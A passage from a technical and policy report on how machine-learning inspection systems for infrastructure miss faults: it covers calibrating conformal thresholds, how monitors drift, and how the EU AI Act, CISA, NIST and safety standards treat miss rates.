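The method guarantees that the expected miss rate for a new fault is no higher than α, provided that the new fault and the calibration faults are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. The new fault's score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The system misses the fault only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of at most 10/200, or 5%. The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is, but a poor model will raise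 many more false alarms.

The method also shows when there are too few faults to meet a strict target. For a miss rate of 1%, the operator needs at least 99 faults. With 98, even a threshold that misses none of them gives a calculated miss rate of 1/99, slightly above the target, so the method would flag everything.

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied this approach to two publicly available image models small enough for low-power cameras. The test used 4,306 images, some with fire or smoke and some with neither. Sandireddy randomly split the images in half, set the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other, then repeated this 200 times. The table shows the results when each image's score comes from its most confident detection.

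| Threshold | YOLOv8n: misses | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: misses | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Calibrated for 10% misses | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Calibrated for 5% misses | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Calibrated for 1% misses | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

At the same threshold of 0.5, one model missed twice as many images with fire or smoke as the other. Calibrating the thresholds brought both models close to each target miss rate. For the 5% target, the typical thresholds were 0.277 and 0.420. Reducing misses from 5% to 1% multiplied false alarms by four or five. No useful threshold could catch some images with a tiny fire on the horizon or a faint plume, because the model detected nothing in them and scored them 0.00.

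Other detectors have the same limitation. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a railway study in which enlarging the boxes drawn around objects was not enough to reach the study's target with two of its three detectors, because a detector that finds nothing in an image leaves no box to enlarge. The review also notes that many conformal guarantees for object detection don't count objects the detector never found. Anyone buying a system with a "conformal guarantee" should therefore ask whether the guarantee covers missed faults or only the position and label of detected ones.

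### What the average leaves out

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. Any one set of 199 faults may give a threshold that is somewhat too high, and about one operator in ten would end up with a true miss rate above 7%. A larger set reduces this variation.

The target miss rate is also an average over all kinds of fault. In Sandireddy's test with a 5% target, the models missed less than 1% of the images that showed both fire and smoke, but more than 8% of those that showed only smoke. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the models did worst on the images that matter most for early warning. The model for damaged power-line fittings discussed earlier missed 16 of the 20 worn hooks, but it would also meet a 5% target because it missed only 3% of the damaged fittings overall.

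The pattern also appears in other applications. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) tested methods for predicting a range that should contain a steel's true fatigue strength 90% of the time. Standard methods achieved this on average but did badly for the strongest quarter of steels, where design margins matter most. *ReCIRC* (Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold to the estimated difficulty of each case. This method had the lowest average risk for the worst-served group in all eight settings tested, but its formal guarantee still applies only to the overall average.

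Angelopoulos and colleagues propose a stricter method, which calculates a threshold for each type of fault and uses the most cautious one. This would limit how often the system misses worn hooks, if the operator had enough examples of them. Twenty would be barely enough for a 5% target, and the threshold would have to be set at the score of the hook that was hardest for the model to recognise. That threshold might cause too many false alarms to manage, and there would still be no guarantee for a type of fault that nobody has listed.

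The calibration faults should come from a parallel run or from random audits, not from the system's own flags. If an operator uses 199 faults that its system flagged at a threshold of 0.5, all of them scored at least 0.5, so the method will recommend a threshold of 0.5 or higher, however many faults the system is missing. Probability-of-detection trials and planted images can also provide known faults, but only of the kinds that someone chose to include.

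Even a good calibration set becomes outdated when the cameras, equipment or weather change. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for this change if the operator knows how the new data differ from the old, but operators often don't know this.

The threshold can instead adjust itself to keep the alarm rate constant, but a lasting fault then causes only a limited number of additional alarms. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses monitors that raise the threshold slightly after every alarm and lower it slightly after every quiet reading. If a fault permanently raises the readings by an amount δ, it causes about δ/η additional alarms in total, where η sets the size of the adjustments. With δ = 1 and η = 0.05, the fault causes about 20 additional alarms before the alarm rate returns to normal, even though the fault is still there.

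A slow fault is even harder to notice. If the same rise takes 20,000 readings and the normal alarm rate is 1%, the 20 additional alarms are spread among about 200 ordinary ones. Atarmla also proved that a monitor that must tolerate harmless drift up to a certain speed can't be relied on to detect faults that develop at up to twice that speed, however it analyses the readings. An operator can avoid this problem by recalibrating the threshold on newly audited faults, which, unlike a steady alarm rate, show how many faults the system misses.

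## Laws, standards and official guidance

Few rules require operators to check what their inspection systems have cleared. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that might. It imposes duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), recent amendments postponed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will probably apply to fewer inspection systems than the category's name suggests.

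### What counts as a safety component

The category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or quality control do not qualify.

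The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. A system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as a critical entity. Two of the six safety functions listed in the guidelines concern inspection: detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, and detecting the need for maintenance or inspections without which the infrastructure could become dangerous. The draft was published in May, two months before the amending law. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

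Suppose that a critical entity runs a gas pipeline and uses three learned systems.

| System | Effect of a miss | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a valve when it detects a leak | gas keeps escaping | high-risk, unless an independent system would also stop the gas |
| Warns an operator of a leak | the operator may not learn of the leak | uncertain |
| Chooses which photographs of the pipeline a person sees | nobody sees the damage | high-risk if no other inspection would find the damage in time |

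The valve is the clearest case, because a system that triggers a safe stop is an example of a safety function in the guidelines. Under the guidelines, providers should still consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

The Commission's examples conflict on warning systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission web page, counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in a power grid to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. But it excludes a system that warns the grid's control centre of impending outages, because the warning is only one precaution among several. The page adds that a false warning would not cause an outage, but it does not discuss the more dangerous error of failing to warn of a real outage.

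The examples also conflict on inspection. In the guidelines, the Commission gives a system that detects worn parts as an example of a safety function, but it excludes a patrol robot in a heating plant because the robot can only detect problems, not act on them. It also excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines because other safety systems continue to work independently.

That last reason suggests classifying the system that selects photographs by how much other inspection the pipeline gets. If people still inspect the whole pipeline, they have other chances to find damage the model misses. But if the pipe will get no other close inspection for years, the model's failure would endanger people, and the amended definition should cover the system. The same software could therefore be high-risk for one operator and not for another, or become high-risk when an operator cuts back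 its patrols.

A vendor might still describe its product as a tool for reviewing images more efficiently, because the provider determines a system's intended purpose. The second part of the definition limits the effect of such a description, because it depends on what happens when the system fails. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work or improve on work a person has already completed. San Diego Gas & Electric's models would have a good claim to this exemption, because they search for damage after a worker has inspected the pole. The claim would be poor for a screening model, which determines what the person inspects. The European Commission also warns that adding a human to the process is not enough to make a system exempt, and that it will assess connected models as one system.

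### Railways, airports and oil pipelines

The category would exclude most of the systems described so far, even if they were all in the EU. It doesn't list railways or airports, and under the guidelines the supply of gas does not include oil pipelines. A machine-learning version of Enbridge's leak-detection software would therefore be excluded, although a similar system on a gas pipeline might be covered.

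AI in railway or aviation products can still count as high-risk under a separate part of the Act. However, the Act lists these products in a section of its annexes where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The EU is supposed to take those duties into account when it writes rules for each sector. The amendments moved machinery to the same section, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley. The main rules for Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot will therefore be those in the EU regulation on railway risk assessment.

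### The duties that bear on misses

A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how it was measured. The Act sets no minimum and doesn't require a detection rate. A provider could therefore report overall accuracy, which makes a mediocre detector look excellent when faults are rare.

Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. This requirement protects well against testing a model only on clean photographs taken in summer. But a representative sample may contain almost no dangerous faults, so the provider also needs a separate set of these rare cases to measure how often the model misses them.

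Human oversight is also compulsory. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. These requirements help people review alarms, but they do little to catch faults in photographs the system has cleared, unless the operator interprets oversight to include checking some of those too.

The system must also record events automatically, and providers and operators must keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. If a drone photographs a tower every three years, an operator that follows the six-month minimum may have deleted the model's score long before anyone finds the missed fault on the next visit. An authority could reasonably argue that the appropriate period in that case is three years, but the Act does not say so.

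Providers must also monitor how their systems perform in use, following a written plan. Random audits of cleared items would fit most naturally here, although the Act doesn't mention them. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties apply. If the template included a question about how the provider will estimate misses among cleared items, that could do more to reveal those misses than any other part of the Act.

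Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident is serious only if it has led to certain harms, such as death, serious injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. If a model misses a crack in a pipe and a worker happens to find it a month later, before it causes harm, nobody has to report a serious incident. However, an operator with reason to believe that the system itself presents a risk must tell the provider and the authority, and stop using it. A series of such discoveries might meet that test, but a single one probably would not.

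McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, says these duties will not cover a system already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, but systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cooley adds that a provider may keep selling units of the same model if the design stays materially the same. This gives operators a reason to keep an old model unchanged, even when a redesign would help it find faults it now misses. The exemption's effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change.

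### Voluntary guidance on misses and fallback

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published more specific guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance states that all actions taken under it are voluntary.

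The agencies warn that people who rely too much on AI can overlook critical safety information when the AI misses it. They advise operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and to compare the false positives with how often real events occur. They add that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in data and require the operators' own expertise. Staff should learn to check the system's output by other means, such as a voltage reading or their own senses.

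Operators should set thresholds at which they return to a system without AI, and every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. This works well when the AI crashes or produces obviously wrong output, but less well when it misses faults, because an operator that does not measure misses will not notice when the system crosses the threshold. The advice to log all of a system's inputs and outputs would help, because an investigator could then look up the score the system gave to an item it cleared.

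The guidance includes a fictional example that shows how easily a plan can overlook missed failures. A company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The only risk listed is that a false alarm might lead the company to replace equipment too early. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. The plan also requires "reliable predictive failure detection" but sets no number for it. A model that missed one rare and violent type of failure could meet all three targets.

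The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun similar work. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST would develop a critical-infrastructure profile for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The two-page note mentions checking plant monitoring systems for changes "outside verified regions of validity", meaning conditions in which nobody has shown that the system works. These checks would address distribution shift, caused for example by a new camera or an unfamiliar flow in a pipe. The note also calls for rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and systems that "degrade gracefully" while alerting their supervisors. It doesn't mention a miss rate, but NIST is still asking for suggestions.

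Fail-safe operation is harder to achieve with a learned detector than with a track circuit, which turns the signals red when it loses power. A learned model may return a low score for a crack it does not recognise, as it does for sound metal, so there is no detectable failure to trigger a safe state.

### Functional safety and learned components

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as an automatic shut-off valve. Its main general standard, IEC 61508, already has something close to a permitted miss rate. For a function that rarely has to act, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed to 1 in 10 at the lowest of four safety integrity levels, 1 in 100 at the second and 1 in 1,000 at the third. If the valve has to close whenever a pipe leaks, a missed leak is such a failure. Demonstrating the 1 in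 100 limit by testing alone would take 299 detections without a miss, as for cracks in nuclear plants, and the 1 in 1,000 limit would take about 3,000.

In practice, engineers apply these limits mainly to hardware that fails at random. For software, the standard prescribes careful development methods, including tests against a written specification. Nobody can write a complete specification of what every crack looks like, which is why developers use a learned model.

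ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was a first attempt at guidance on using AI in safety-related systems. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without requiring any. It sorts AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. According to ISO/IEC, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions.

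A conventional safeguard is often the best choice for a valve. A simple pressure limit can close the valve even if the AI model misses the leak, at least when the leak is large. No simple rule can recognise the cracks that a model misses in photographs, so the only independent safeguard there is another inspection.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will go further. According to the abstract in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, its first part sets requirements for the same three uses, and engineers should apply it together with existing functional-safety standards. The British standards body BSI says it also includes specific details on machine learning. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Such a specification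 binds an operator only if a law, regulator or contract refers to it.

### What nuclear regulators have published

Nuclear regulators have published principles rather than AI-specific limits. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and US regulators issued a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper, which is not a regulation, recommends matching safeguards to the consequences of a failure and the system's degree of autonomy.

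The US regulator's strategic plan for AI, published in 2023, describes four levels of autonomy, from a machine that assists a person's decision to one that decides without human intervention. A model that screens scans is hard to place on this scale because it assists an analyst with the scans it flags but makes the final decision on the ones it clears. Regulators should classify such a model by how it handles the scans it clears, since a person cannot correct its mistakes on those.

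### How the documents compare

| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | CISA and partners | NIST concept note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | yes, from December 2027 | no | no |
| Stated miss rate | an accuracy figure, but the provider chooses the measure | operators should know what misses to expect | no |
| Tests on rare faults | representative data, with no minimum number of rare faults | notes that edge cases are hard to capture | rigorous testing in general |
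| Checks of cleared items | not mentioned, but the monitoring plan could include them | not mentioned, but full logs would make them easier | no |
| Reports of misses that caused no accident | only if the system itself appears to present a risk | vendors should disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice | no |

TR 5469 and the nuclear regulators' joint paper require none of the four, because neither document sets binding requirements.

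Rules for particular inspections are often stricter than these general documents. European nuclear qualification can require a model to find every flaw above a certain size in a blind trial. The US track inspection waiver effectively requires people to check items the system has cleared, because they must keep inspecting the track and report what they find.

### Should there be a limit on misses?

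Operators and vendors have good reasons to object if a regulator sets a maximum miss rate. Many dangerous faults are so rare that nobody could prove compliance, and a provider under pressure to pass might fill its test with easy artificial faults. A single limit would also treat a rusty bolt and a worn hook alike, though the regulator could set a separate limit for each type of fault. A provider could meet almost any limit by flagging nearly everything, which would swamp reviewers with false alarms. Human inspectors seldom have to meet such a limit, so requiring it only of models could keep human inspection in use even where it performs worse.

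Supporters of a limit can answer that "appropriate accuracy" is almost impossible to enforce without a number. Aviation and functional safety standards already base permitted failure rates on the harm a failure could cause, so the idea is neither new nor impractical. A limit would also counteract the financial pressure to tighten thresholds. If a provider can't find enough faults to show that its system meets the limit, the limit should stay in place and people should keep inspecting.

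The objections are strong reasons not to set one universal limit, but weak reasons not to require publication of what is known. If a utility tests its model on 20 worn hooks and the model finds them all, the utility can report that result and state that the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It should also publish the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

A regulator could require such figures for each critical type of fault now, along with the results of random audits of cleared items. It could then set limits for the faults that have enough test examples, such as cracks in standard nuclear welds. For faults with too few examples, the published uncertainty would help it decide how much human inspection an operator may drop.
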